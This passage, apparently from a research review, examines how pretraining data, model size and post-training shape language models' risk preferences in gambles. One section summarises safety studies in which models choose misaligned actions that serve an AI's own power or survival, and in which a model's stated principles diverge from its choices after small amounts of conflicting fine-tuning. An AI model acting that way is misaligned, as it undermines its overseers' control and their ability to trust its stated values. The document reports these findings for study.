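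The researchers varied the numbers in the equations. In the "ecological" dataset, amounts from 0 to 300 followed a power law with an exponent of −0.945, midway between the two figures from the British bank. Probabilities followed a U-shaped distribution, Beta(0.27, 0.27), which matches the frequencies of English probability phrases and puts about 60 percent of probabilities within 0.1 of zero or one. In the "uniform" dataset, every amount and every probability was equally common, so only 20 percent of probabilities fell within that range.

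Each dataset also had a version with corrupted answers, to show how much correct arithmetic contributed. According to the paper's main text, half the answers had the wrong sign, but according to a note to the results, the answers were missing and the signs were random.

After pretraining, the researchers froze the model and gave it the expected-value calculations for choice problems that people had faced in earlier experiments. They extracted the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers its final layer uses to represent an input, and used them in a regression to predict how often people chose each option. The table shows the share of the variation in human choices that each method explained in the largest set of risky choices, drawn from a collection of about 13,000 problems.

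| Basis of the prediction | Fit to all the data | Fit to held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, ecological | 70.8% | 57.7% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, uniform | 69.3% | 56.4% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, ecological, spoiled answers | 61.4% | 38.5% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, uniform, spoiled answers | 57.5% | 38.5% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, untrained | 21.0% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct, embeddings of the problem in words | 66.2% | 54.0% |
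| Llama 3 70B Instruct, its own choices | 14.2% | not given |
| Prospect theory | 51.5% | not given |
| Neural network trained on the human choices | 82.7% | 62.3% |

The two columns use different regressions and measures of fit, so figures are comparable only within a column. The held-out column is more reliable because a regression on hundreds of embedding values can fit some of the noise in its training data. On the held-out data, a tiny model trained on arithmetic came within five percentage points of a network trained directly on people's choices.

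Correct answers mattered far more than realistic numbers. Restoring the correct answers raised the ecological model's held-out fit from 38.5 to 57.7 percent, but replacing uniform numbers with realistic ones added only 1.3 points. Another experiment combined three distributions of probabilities with three of amounts, and all nine models scored between 55.5 and 57.7 percent. Cutting the data from a million equations to 10,000 made no difference to the full-size model, but a version with 30,000 parameters explained only about 30 percent.

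Realistic numbers did affect the shape of the model's internal curves. When the researchers reduced the ecological model's embeddings to a single dimension, the results resembled the curves of prospect theory, with a probability-weighting parameter (γ) of 0.58, value-curve exponents of 0.42 for gains and 0.45 for losses, and a loss-aversion coefficient of 1.4. The probability weights are very close to those of Tversky and Kahneman's students, but the value curve bends much more and losses get less extra weight. Models trained on uniform numbers or spoiled answers showed fewer of these human-like distortions.

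Number statistics and practice at calculating expected values can therefore be enough to produce human-like representations of gambles. But Arithmetic-GPT never chose between gambles. The predictions came from the regression, which the researchers had fitted to human choices. A model can contain the information needed to predict cautious people's choices without being cautious itself, and Llama 3 seems to be an example. Its embeddings explained 66 percent of the variation in human choices, but its own choices explained only 14 percent.

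Llama 3 also casts doubt on the idea that natural number frequencies shape the choices of large models. Its pretraining text presumably contained numbers at roughly their natural frequencies, yet its embeddings showed fewer prospect-theory distortions than those of the ecological Arithmetic-GPT. Post-training may have removed the distortions, or reducing the embeddings to one dimension may have hidden them. Either way, a result from a model trained only on equations may not apply to one trained on much of the web.

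The experiment is even less useful for explaining the differences between commercial models. Number frequencies could explain why Claude Opus 5 valued the 20-token gamble less than GPT-5.6 Sol did only if the frequencies differed between the two models' pretraining data and that difference affected their choices. Outsiders cannot check the first condition, and the nearly equal scores of the nine Arithmetic-GPT models give little reason to expect the second. The second is still possible, since two models can predict human choices equally well while representing amounts with differently shaped curves.

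### Attitudes that people have written down

Pretraining text also records what people think about risk. A personal-finance column may tell readers to build up savings before they buy shares, while a forum post celebrates a bet that paid off. A novel may end with a gambler's ruin. A statistics textbook may treat the gamble with the higher expected value as the only correct answer. The model learns to predict each of these texts in its own context, so pretraining need not produce a single attitude to risk.

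A simplified formula describes the result:

P(risky | prompt) = Σ P(speaker | prompt) × P(risky | speaker)

The sum is over the kinds of speaker who could be answering. Real models may not represent speakers this explicitly, but the formula shows why a model's answers when it imitates someone are a poor guide to its answers by default.

Suppose the only speakers are a financial adviser, who takes a certain gamble 20 percent of the time, and a trader, who takes it 80 percent of the time. When a prompt doesn't specify a speaker, Model A gives the adviser's answer a 75 percent weight and the trader's 25 percent, so it gambles 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 80 = 35 percent of the time. Model B has the opposite weights and gambles 65 percent of the time. If the prompt tells them to answer as a trader, both gamble 80 percent of the time, so an experiment that assigns personas would not detect the 30-point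 difference between their defaults.

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave two open models descriptions of 400 fictional people, half men and half women. In the first task, the models classified each person's attitude to risk. In the second, they played the person and divided $10 between a stock-market fund and a Treasury note. In the third, they played the person and chose between gambles and sure amounts, and the researchers fitted prospect theory to these choices.

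| Measure | Llama 3 8B, men | Llama 3 8B, women | OLMo 2 7B, men | OLMo 2 7B, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as risk-loving | 44% | 4% | 66% | 4.5% |
| Amount in stocks | $6.33 | $5.11 | $7.13 | $6.50 |
| Exponent for gains (α) | 1.218 | 1.219 | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| Loss aversion (λ) | 0.52 | 0.49 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

Both models associate risk-taking with men and with youth. Llama 3 labelled 34 percent of people in their twenties as risk-loving, but only 12 percent of those in their fifties. The gap between men and women shrank in the investment task and disappeared when the models chose between gambles. Evidently, neither model could apply its stereotype about who takes risks to a set of gambles.

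The descriptions may have exaggerated the effect of gender in the simpler tasks. A third model wrote them and included jobs, hobbies and politics as well as gender and age. The paper's example is a 28-year-old man interested in day trading, so a model could label him risk-loving without using his sex.

In the gambles, the difference between the two models was much larger than any between personas. Llama 3 had a convex curve for gains, which implies risk seeking, and gave losses less weight than gains, whereas OLMo 2 was almost neutral on both measures. Each model seems to have a default attitude to risk that role-play did not change. The results could also reflect a fixed habit of answering, such as accepting the same sure amounts on every list. The prompts also stated each gamble's expected value, which may have encouraged neutral answers. Even if the defaults are real, the two models differ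 in both pretraining and post-training, so the comparison cannot show which stage produced them.

The language of the prompt offers another way to bring out different parts of the pretraining text. If Chinese writing were more cautious about money than English writing, a model might become more cautious when it reads and answers in Chinese. Song and colleagues, who had GPT-4o and o1-mini play survey participants, estimated the risk aversion (ρ) that each model's answers implied in both languages:

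| City | Real participants | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | o1-mini, English | o1-mini, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

For Nanjing, switching to Chinese had a large effect on GPT-4o. In terms of the $50-or-$150 gamble, it lowered the certainty equivalent from about $95 to $87. The other three changes were small, and o1-mini became less cautious for Hong Kong, so the results do not support the idea that Chinese text is simply more cautious. The researchers suggest that the models miss cultural cues in Chinese because they learned mostly from English. This is a conjecture, since OpenAI has not published the training data.

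When GPT-4o was prompted in English to imitate participants from the four cities, it was more risk-averse than the real participants in all of them, including Sydney, where its ρ was 1.39 and theirs was 0.42. One explanation is that the model falls back on its own tendency when a description gives it too little to go on. Another is that it overestimates how cautious people are. In the formula, either the weights on the speakers or the predictions for each speaker could be wrong, and the answers alone are not enough to tell which.

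A developer's country is a weak proxy for the content of a model's pretraining text. Models from different countries also differ in size and post-training, and models from the same country can be very different. In the 50-model survey, ChatGLM-6B and Baichuan-13B-Chat, both from Chinese developers, scored near opposite ends of the Eckel-Grossman scale, although the figures for Baichuan-13B-Chat are doubtful.

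A more direct test would be to continue pretraining a base model on financial text and compare it with a second copy trained on an equal amount of unrelated text. It is hard to predict whether the financial text would make the model more or less willing to take risks, because brokers' documents often warn about losses, while much writing about investment describes people who made money from bold decisions. Two financial collections of the same size could therefore have opposite effects.

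### Changing the text on purpose

The clearest evidence that pretraining text can change a model's choices comes from AI safety research. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave worse because their training text includes so much about badly behaved AI. They pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents about AI systems facing dilemmas, with the systems choosing well in one version's documents and badly in the other's.

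The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions. One was "misaligned", meaning that it served the AI's own power or survival at the expense of what people wanted. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to either the official specification or the AI's own values. Some questions had matching synthetic documents, about 2,800 per question in each direction. Others came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

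| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, matching documents | Misaligned choices, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect even on questions without matching documents, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. The bad examples had only a small effect, and none on the textbook questions. Each result comes from a single training run, so the rise from 45 to 51 percent is much less convincing than the drop from 45 to 9 percent.

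All four models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of SFT on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers. The effect of pretraining on aligned-AI text persisted. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model whose pretraining included text about aligned AI. But the model whose pretraining included text about misaligned AI now chose the misaligned action less often than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and her co-authors suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. Pretraining effects can therefore reverse as well as fade, and the base models alone were not enough to predict how the models would rank after post-training.

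The timing of the extra documents also matters. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes further training of a Llama base model on synthetic documents about compassion for animals. It suggests that documents seen last may have more influence because the model learned them most recently, but that mixing them in from the start might work better still. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, late documents had the larger effect on base models, but after post-training, models that had seen aligned documents throughout pretraining did slightly better. They chose the misaligned action 13.2 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for models that saw the documents only in the last 1 percent.

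Newer experiments found that such effects can be fragile. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studied midtraining, a stage of further pretraining on selected documents that comes before post-training. The models acted as dispatchers who assign crews to trading voyages. One group was trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both were then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which the two principles led to the same choice. In new cases where the principles conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and the profit model maximised profit 92 percent of the time.

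The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with choices that favoured the opposite principle. These conflicting examples amounted to at most 80,000 tokens, less than 0.05 percent of the midtraining text. The charter model's adherence to the charter fell from 90 to 13 percent, and the profit model's preference for profit fell from 92 to 46 percent. Yet the charter model retained its knowledge of the charter and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so its stated principles were again a poor guide to its choices.

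The effect of the charter documents also depended on the type of post-training. In a different model, it was 34 percent after supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous examples, but only 8 percent after reinforcement learning without step-by-step reasoning.

The content of the post-training examples can explain why these results differ. The safety examples used to post-train the 6.9-billion-parameter models were mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and had little to do with an AI seeking power, so they left the tendency from pretraining largely unchanged. The 164 dispatch examples dealt directly with the choice that the researchers later tested. If the same holds for risk, an attitude from pretraining should survive post-training that rarely covers gambles or investment, but a few hundred examples of cautious financial advice could be enough to override it.

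That remains an extrapolation, because the main tests in these experiments contain no gambles. Seizing resources may be risky for an AI, but the questions include no probabilities or payoffs from which to calculate a risk preference. The dispatch experiments come closer, since Baines and colleagues varied how much more the charter's preferred crew cost and measured how the model's choices changed. But the extra cost was certain, so the model was trading money against rules rather than uncertainty.

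A similar experiment on risk could use two copies of a pretraining collection. One copy would include added documents in which AI assistants take the sure amount, and the other would include added documents in which they take the gamble. The computing required is a serious obstacle, as each of the four main runs by Tice and her co-authors took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a way to use less computing by placing several controlled experiments inside one pretraining run. A one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained in this way had almost the same loss curves as the original. The paper also notes that developers of open-source models rarely include such experiments in their training runs.

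### Shared text and different models

Pretraining text may not explain why models differ, because developers collect much of it from the same web, which should make their models similar. Shared text could have produced the risk aversion common to Buchanan and Foster's twelve models.

A rough calculation supports the objection. Suppose two developers have nine tenths of their text about gambles in common, and 70 percent of the people in that common text take the sure amount. The overall percentage taking the sure amount can then range from 63, if everyone in the remaining tenth gambles, to 73, if nobody does. Models that only reproduced these frequencies could differ by at most 10 percentage points.

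But a model predicts what comes next in a particular context, and the amount of overlap depends on that context. When someone asks a chatbot about a gamble, text about how AI assistants answer questions may matter more than all the writing about money. There is much less text about AI assistants, so synthetic documents can make up a large part of it. This may be why adding 1 percent more documents could cut misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent. A data difference that seems negligible across all pretraining text can still be a large share of the relevant text.

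Developers also differ in which sources they include, how often they repeat them, what they filter out and how much synthetic text they add. They rarely publish the details. Zhu and colleagues note that Meta released the parameters of its Llama models but only summary statistics about the training text. Without those details, it is hard to rule out the pretraining explanation, but their absence isn't evidence for it, since one could cite an unknown difference in data to explain any result.

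Researchers can make some useful comparisons without knowing what the pretraining text contains. They can test base models to see whether a preference exists before post-training, and exchange fine-tuning data between base models to see whether the preference stays with the base model. Developers also often pretrain models of several sizes on nearly the same text, so when those models make different choices, the text is unlikely to be the reason.

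## Model size and capability

Within a model family, models with more parameters usually do better at exams, arithmetic and coding. If a larger model also gambles more often, it may be calculating the value of the gamble more accurately, or it may have a different utility curve. Most of the evidence fits a gain in accuracy and consistency better than a change in the curve, but few comparisons isolate size from other differences between models.

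### Competence that looks like taste

Take an 80 percent chance of $5,000, which has an expected value of $4,000, and compare it with a sure amount. Suppose a small risk-neutral model calculates the expected value correctly on 60 percent of attempts. On the others it falls back on a habit and gambles only one time in ten. A large risk-neutral model has the same habit but gets the calculation right 95 percent of the time. For contrast, an error-free but risk-averse model has a CRRA utility function with ρ = 0.5, which gives the gamble a certainty equivalent of $3,200. The three models gamble this often:

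| Sure amount | Small, risk-neutral | Large, risk-neutral | Error-free, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 64% | 96% | 100% |
| $3,500 | 64% | 96% | 0% |
| $4,500 | 4% | under 1% | 0% |

When the sure amount is $3,500, gambling rises from 64 to 96 percent with model size because larger models make fewer calculation errors. An experimenter who offered only that amount might wrongly conclude that larger models like risk more. When the sure amount is $2,000, the small model still turns down a third of these very favourable gambles, while the risk-averse model accepts them all. Risk aversion changes the sure amount at which a model stops gambling, whereas calculation errors affect choices above and below that amount. If the small model had a habit of gambling nine times in ten, it would instead seem risk-seeking, taking the gamble over a sure $4,500 in 36 percent of cases.

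A larger model may also recognise the problem from its training data. In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky offered people a choice between an 80 percent chance of 4,000 and a sure 3,000. Many textbooks repeat the example, along with the finding that most people take the sure amount. A model that has memorised such a discussion could give the expected-value answer or the popular one without weighing the options. Neither answer would be good evidence of how it handles unfamiliar numbers.

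### From 7 to 32 billion parameters

Ge and colleagues tested open models with 7 billion parameters and others with 30 or 32 billion. They measured how closely each model's choices correlated with those of an expected-payoff maximiser and with those of 360 people. The larger models' choices generally correlated more closely with both.

A model's choices can reach a correlation of about 0.75 with both the people's choices and the payoff maximiser's, even though those two have a correlation of only 0.14 with each other. A small model that often picks an option because of its position in the list will do badly on both measures, and losing that habit could raise both correlations without any change in its attitude to risk.

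Randomness has a similar effect. Suppose a model picks the option with the higher expected value 60 percent of the time on every question. Its correlation with the payoff maximiser would be perfect with unlimited repetitions, but sampling noise would lower it to about 0.54 with the ten repetitions per question used in this experiment.

Choosing between the gambles also requires accurate arithmetic. One pair offers a 33 percent chance of 100 or a 34 percent chance of 96. The expected values are 33 and 32.64, so a small calculation error is enough to reverse the choice.

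In another condition, the models received a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of stated probabilities. Nearly all the open models then moved away from payoff maximisation. The paper calls the larger models' shifts "sharper" but their departures from payoff maximisation milder than those of the 7-billion-parameter models. This again fits an explanation based on competence, because a model has to estimate each option's average payoff from the list before it can compare the options.

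The 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Olmo 3's reasoning model are the closest thing to a matched pair. With stated probabilities, both had a fitted value-function exponent of 1.33 and a probability-weighting parameter of 1.16. An exponent above 1 would normally suggest risk seeking, but an agent with both fitted parameters at 1 would choose the same options on these three pairs of gambles, so the fit can't distinguish a risk-seeking model from a risk-neutral one. GPT-5.1's results also show how loosely the data constrain the curve, since its estimated exponent of 0.87 fell outside its 95 percent interval of 1.28 to 1.35.

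The two Olmo models differ more clearly on the payoff lists. After supervised fine-tuning, choice consistency (β) was about 22 for gains and 11 for losses in the smaller model, compared with 418 and 355 in the larger one. Curvature did not clearly differ, as the exponents were 0.78 and 0.88 with overlapping intervals. After the next stage, direct preference optimisation, both models reached the maximum β of 1,000 for gains, so the smaller model had caught up on that measure.

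Larger models were not always more consistent. When probabilities were stated, the conversational versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 30B had almost the same β for gains (57 and 56), and both were close to random for losses. The two models also come from different generations, so opposing effects of size and training could have offset each other.

### Coherence and risk neutrality

A broader claim about scale comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, who tested whether models have coherent preferences. They used 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models which of two outcomes they preferred. They presented the options in both orders and fitted this model to the answers:

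P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ measures how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logit rule's.

More capable models had firmer preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. They also had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Cycles occurred in less than 1 percent of sampled triples for the largest models, whereas coin flips would produce them in 25 percent.

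The researchers then tested whether the utility of a lottery equals the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. More capable models had a smaller mean error, including on implicit lotteries, where the model has to supply the probabilities itself (for example, a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election). For implicit lotteries, the correlation between error and capability was −0.68, so capability accounts for a little under half of the variation in error between models.

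A model can pass this test and still be risk-averse. An agent with logarithmic utility, for example, passes it perfectly but values an even chance of $50 or $150 at only $86.60. Greater coherence could make a model more reliably risk-averse. Mazeika and colleagues found that logarithmic curves often fitted models' utilities for different quantities of a good, such as human lives, very well. If a model applied such a curve to a lottery, it would treat an even chance of saving 50 or 150 people as no better than saving 87 for certain. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that coherence is uninformative without some constraint on which utility functions are possible.

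The test also assumes that how reliably a model chooses between outcomes reflects the sizes of the utility gaps between them. It estimates the gaps from that reliability, not from the model's choices between gambles. Suppose a model picks x over y 84 percent of the time and y over z equally often, with the same σ for all three. The fitted utility of y is then halfway between those of x and z, so the model should be indifferent between y and an even chance of x or z. If its reliability reflects something else, such as how clearly the outcomes are worded, it could fail the test even though it maximises expected utility.

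In the plots of preference cycles and lottery errors, "scale" means a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, not its number of parameters. A small recent model can therefore rank above a much larger old one. The results link coherence to capability, which could come from more parameters, better data or better post-training.

The more capable models also had more similar utilities. The researchers hypothesize that overlapping pretraining data is the reason. If this convergence extended to gambles over money and other resources, leading models should have similar risk preferences. But in 2026, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had different risk preferences when choosing for a person, which suggests the convergence does not extend that far.

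### Newer models and larger models

Release order is another poor substitute for size. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as if they were stages in one model's development. They told each version to maximise its total points and gave it 30 sessions of 90 choices between a sure number of points and a gamble with even odds.

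GPT-4 gambled about as often as GPT-3.5, but the rate then rose with each version, and GPT-4.1's was close to that of human participants. The researchers fitted a model that separates several possible causes:

- Consistency rose with every version.
- Loss aversion fell overall, and in GPT-4.1 it dropped below the neutral level.
- The bias towards gambling for gains, whatever the options are worth, was negative in GPT-4 and GPT-4o but positive in GPT-4.1. A bias of 0.2 would mean that a model gambles automatically in 20 percent of such trials and compares the options in the rest.
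- The curvature of utility showed no significant change (p = 0.074).

The increase in gambling therefore doesn't require a change in curvature, although a p-value of 0.074 is weak evidence that curvature stayed the same. Better calculation can't explain everything, because loss aversion is part of an agent's attitude to risk. Better obedience to the instruction to maximise points could have reduced loss aversion to neutral, but would not have pushed it lower.

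None of this shows an effect of size. OpenAI has not published the number of parameters in GPT-4 or its successors, and GPT-4o's much lower price suggests it may be smaller than GPT-4. The training data and post-training could also have changed with every release. Thirty sessions make the estimates for each version more precise, but there are still only four versions to infer a trend from.

The 50-model survey, *AI as Decision-Maker*, includes parameter count in its regressions but assigns 200 billion parameters to every model whose size is unknown, so it treats GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o as the same size. The estimated relationships with size are small. If the unit is billions of parameters, an extra 100 billion is associated with a questionnaire score about 0.4 points lower, while the relationships with the Gneezy-Potters bet and the Eckel-Grossman choice are not significant. The regressions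 also control for the models' self-descriptions, so they would miss any effect size has through those self-descriptions.

The survey's published averages allow a more direct comparison within families:

| Model | Gneezy-Potters bet | Eckel-Grossman score | Real investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | $1.39 | 2.14 | 3.57 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | $1.92 | 2.90 | 5.41 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | $2.86 | 1.88 | 5.30 |
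| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | $4.26 | 4.98 | 6.76 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | $4.06 | 5.00 | 7.57 |
| Gemma 2 2B | $0.00 | 1.53 | 2.75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | $0.00 | 2.91 | 6.97 |
| Gemma 2 27B | $3.49 | 2.26 | 2.42 |

Bets rise with size in Llama 2, but the largest model picks the safest Eckel-Grossman options. Gemma 2 shows no common trend across the tasks. In Llama 3, a ninefold increase in size barely changes the averages, although it reduces the spread of answers in all three tasks. The change of generation matters more, since Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, which have the same nominal size, differ more in every task than the two Llama 3 models do. Meta changed both the pretraining data and the post-training between the generations, so either could be responsible.

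How a researcher runs a model can affect its attitude to risk more than its size does. The survey also includes a version of Llama 2 7B Chat with its parameters compressed to 4 bits to save memory. This version bet $5.20 on average, compared with $1.39 for the original, and 94 percent of its valid answers described it as risk-loving, compared with 4 percent. The cause could be the compression, or a difference in software or prompt format. In either case, a size comparison is unreliable if the larger models run in compressed form and the smaller ones do not.

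### Architecture

The survey suggests that "transformer configurations and parameter scales", along with training data and alignment, help explain the differences between models. It does not test the claim about architecture, and comparing its models' averages would not test it either, because the models differ in too many other ways.

Architecture could plausibly affect how a model responds to risk. The number of layers limits how much calculation a model can do before it produces a one-token answer, and the way it processes position could affect how strongly it prefers the option listed first. These features would mainly affect how accurate and consistent the model's choices are. An architecture that represented large amounts less distinctly than small ones could change the shape of the utility curve itself, but the effect would probably also depend on the numbers in the training text.

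Some architectures make a model's size ambiguous. Qwen3 30B, a mixture-of-experts model, has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. It has about four times as many parameters as a conventional 7-billion-parameter model but uses less than half as many per token. To test the effect of architecture directly, researchers would have to train different designs on the same data, with several random starting points for each, and compare the models' choices.

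### A clean comparison of sizes

A clean test of the effect of size would compare base models of different sizes from a single family, with the same architecture and pretraining data. Zhu and colleagues varied the size of Arithmetic-GPT while holding its data fixed, but they did not have the model choose between gambles. EleutherAI's Pythia family would suit a test of models' own choices, because its models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text in the same order.

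Researchers could offer small and large models the same gamble against many sure amounts, and state the expected values in half of the prompts. Since base models may not answer questions reliably, researchers could compare the probabilities that each model gives to the two options as continuations of the prompt, with the options in both orders. If size improves only calculation, the gap between small and large models should narrow when the prompt states the expected values. If size changes the utility curve, large models should still switch from the gamble to the sure amount at a different value than small models do.

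Checkpoints saved during pretraining would help separate the effects of size and capability. A large model partway through pretraining may predict text only as well as a smaller model that has finished. If the two make similar choices, and the large model's choices then change as it improves, capability is the better explanation. If the two models' choices differ even when they predict text equally well, size may have an effect of its own.

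The smallest models might respond almost at random to any gamble, leaving no preference to compare. Even a clear result would apply only to base models, since post-training can remove a difference in consistency between model sizes, as it did for the two Olmo models.

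## Instruction tuning and safety tuning

A base model and the instruction-tuned model made from it have the same size, architecture and pretraining text. If they choose differently between gambles when questioned in the same way, the cause must lie in post-training. Wang and colleagues compared two such pairs. *AI as Decision-Maker* reports the effects of giving finished models extra training in ethical behaviour. Both studies found clear changes in how models answer questions about risk, but it is less clear that the models' preferences changed, or that ethics was the reason.

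### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

Six models, including the two pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, answered the 13-item questionnaire on financial risk tolerance, in which a higher score means more willingness to take risks. Some prompts were neutral, while others asked the model to answer as a cautious or an aggressive investor. The last column of the table gives the share of held-out lottery choices that each model's best-fitting utility function predicted.

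| Model | Neutral prompt | Cautious prompt | Aggressive prompt | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.76 | 21.36 | 31.16 | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 25.64 | 14.69 | 42.15 | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 26.92 | 17.92 | 38.16 | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 22.72 | 15.92 | 44.60 | 82.7% |

With neutral prompts, the tuned models scored about two points lower for Llama and four for Qwen. The "average" band runs from 23 to 28, and the tuned Qwen model's score falls within it only when rounded up.

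A base model can score as average without having a moderate attitude to risk. Each item has two to four options with scores from 1 upwards, so a model that picked at random would total about 20 to 33 points. The small drops in score could mean that tuning made moderate models slightly more cautious, or that it replaced some random answers with more considered ones.

Tuning had a much larger effect on how much the prompts could change a model's behavior. The gap between results under the cautious and aggressive prompts grew from about 10 to 27 points in Llama, and from 20 to 29 in Qwen. The tuned models were better at playing the investor the prompt described, as one would expect from training on instructions.

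The better predictions suggest that tuning also made the models' choices more consistent. A tuned model might have the same utility curve as its base model but follow it more reliably, so that β rises while ρ stays the same. This explanation is plausible and matches what happened to the smaller Olmo model during preference optimisation, but these fits are too fragile to establish it.

Epstein-Zin utility, which economists designed for choices that play out over time, fit Llama's choices best. When applied to a single lottery, the researchers' version ranks options by their certainty equivalents, as a CRRA function with the same risk aversion would. The two functions should therefore be able to predict equally well, but Epstein-Zin utility predicted 93.9 percent of the tuned model's choices and CRRA utility only 55.8 percent. The gap probably comes from the fitting procedure. The functions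 other than Epstein-Zin predicted between 50 and 57 percent of choices for both the base and the tuned model.

Llama's fitted risk aversion rose from 0.91 in the base model to 3.53 after tuning, but the base model's choices added almost no information to its estimate, so 0.91 is not a usable baseline. Taken literally, the rise would lower the certainty equivalent of the $50-or-$150 gamble from about $88 to $64. The researchers used a Bayesian method, which begins with a range of plausible values and narrows it as data come in. Their initial range for this parameter had a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60. After they fitted the base model's choices, the mean was 0.91 and the standard deviation was 0.59.

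Qwen's fitted risk aversion changed little, from 0.66 to 0.56, a difference of about $1 on the same gamble. The published accuracies for the base and tuned models are identical for six of the seven utility functions, and so are the estimates of β. A copying error seems more likely than such a close match between two different models, so the rise from 74.9 to 82.7 percent needs checking.

The researchers also used different prompt formats for models with and without instruction tuning, and dropped questions that a model failed to answer after repeated attempts. The tuned models' choices could be more orderly partly because of the format. Even a perfect comparison of this kind could not separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of the rest of post-training, because Qwen's developers trained the model on human preferences as well as on instructions.

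### Extra training in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

*AI as Decision-Maker* isolates the effect of a single round of training. The training dataset comes from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and contains 178 requests to an AI assistant: 58 about harmlessness, 59 about helpfulness and 61 about honesty. Each request has a good and a bad answer. For example, when a user asks how to make a dangerous bomb, the good answer is to refuse and the bad one is to explain how.

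The researchers used supervised fine-tuning for this "HHH tuning", named after the three qualities, and applied it to five models: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first trained on three quarters of the examples and tested on the rest, then trained the final versions on all 178. They also made three narrower versions of Mistral, each trained on the examples for one quality. They then repeated the survey's risk tasks 100 times with each version.

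| Version of Mistral | Questionnaire (0 to 10) | Gneezy-Potters bet | Eckel-Grossman (1 to 6) | Real investment (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before HHH tuning | 6.28 | $5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 |
| Harmless examples only | 6.27 | $3.62 | 4.05 | 5.40 |
| Helpful examples only | 7.02 | $4.71 | 2.00 | 6.92 |
| Honest examples only | 6.03 | $3.77 | 2.00 | 6.26 |
| All three | 4.05 | $1.05 | 2.00 | 3.49 |

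(The paper's text gives 4.05 as the starting Eckel-Grossman score, but in its table that is the score of the harmless-only version.)

The version trained on helpful, honest and harmless examples was more cautious than the original model in every task. When asked directly about its attitude to risk, it answered "risk-averse" in all 100 runs, compared with 35 of the original's 89 valid answers. The narrower versions also answered "risk-averse" every time, but training on helpful or honest examples alone increased the amount invested in stocks, and training on harmless examples alone left the questionnaire score unchanged.

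The effects of the three kinds of example do not add up to the effect of the full set. Adding the separate changes would give a real-investment score of about 6.9, higher than the original model's, but the fully tuned model scored 3.49. On the questionnaire, the sum would be about 6.8, but the model scored 4.05. The gap may come from combining the three kinds or from the number of examples, since the full set has three times as many as any of its parts.

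The researchers next told each version that it was a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse agent. The average Gneezy-Potters bets were:

| Version of Mistral | Told to be risk-loving | Told to be risk-neutral | Told to be risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before HHH tuning | $8.76 | $7.16 | $1.78 |
| Harmless examples only | $9.00 | $4.39 | $0.10 |
| Helpful examples only | $8.62 | $6.85 | $3.92 |
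| Honest examples only | $4.01 | $4.10 | $4.33 |
| All three | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |

The researchers conclude that alignment creates a lasting bias towards caution that prompts cannot easily override. Only the last row fits this conclusion. The harmless-only version, whose training is closest to the usual meaning of safety tuning, responded to the instructions more strongly than the original. The honest-only version did not respond to them, but it kept betting about $4 rather than becoming more cautious. Even the fully tuned version followed instructions on the questionnaire, scoring 6.22 when told to be risk-loving and 4.08 when told to be risk-averse.

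### Caution or a stuck answer

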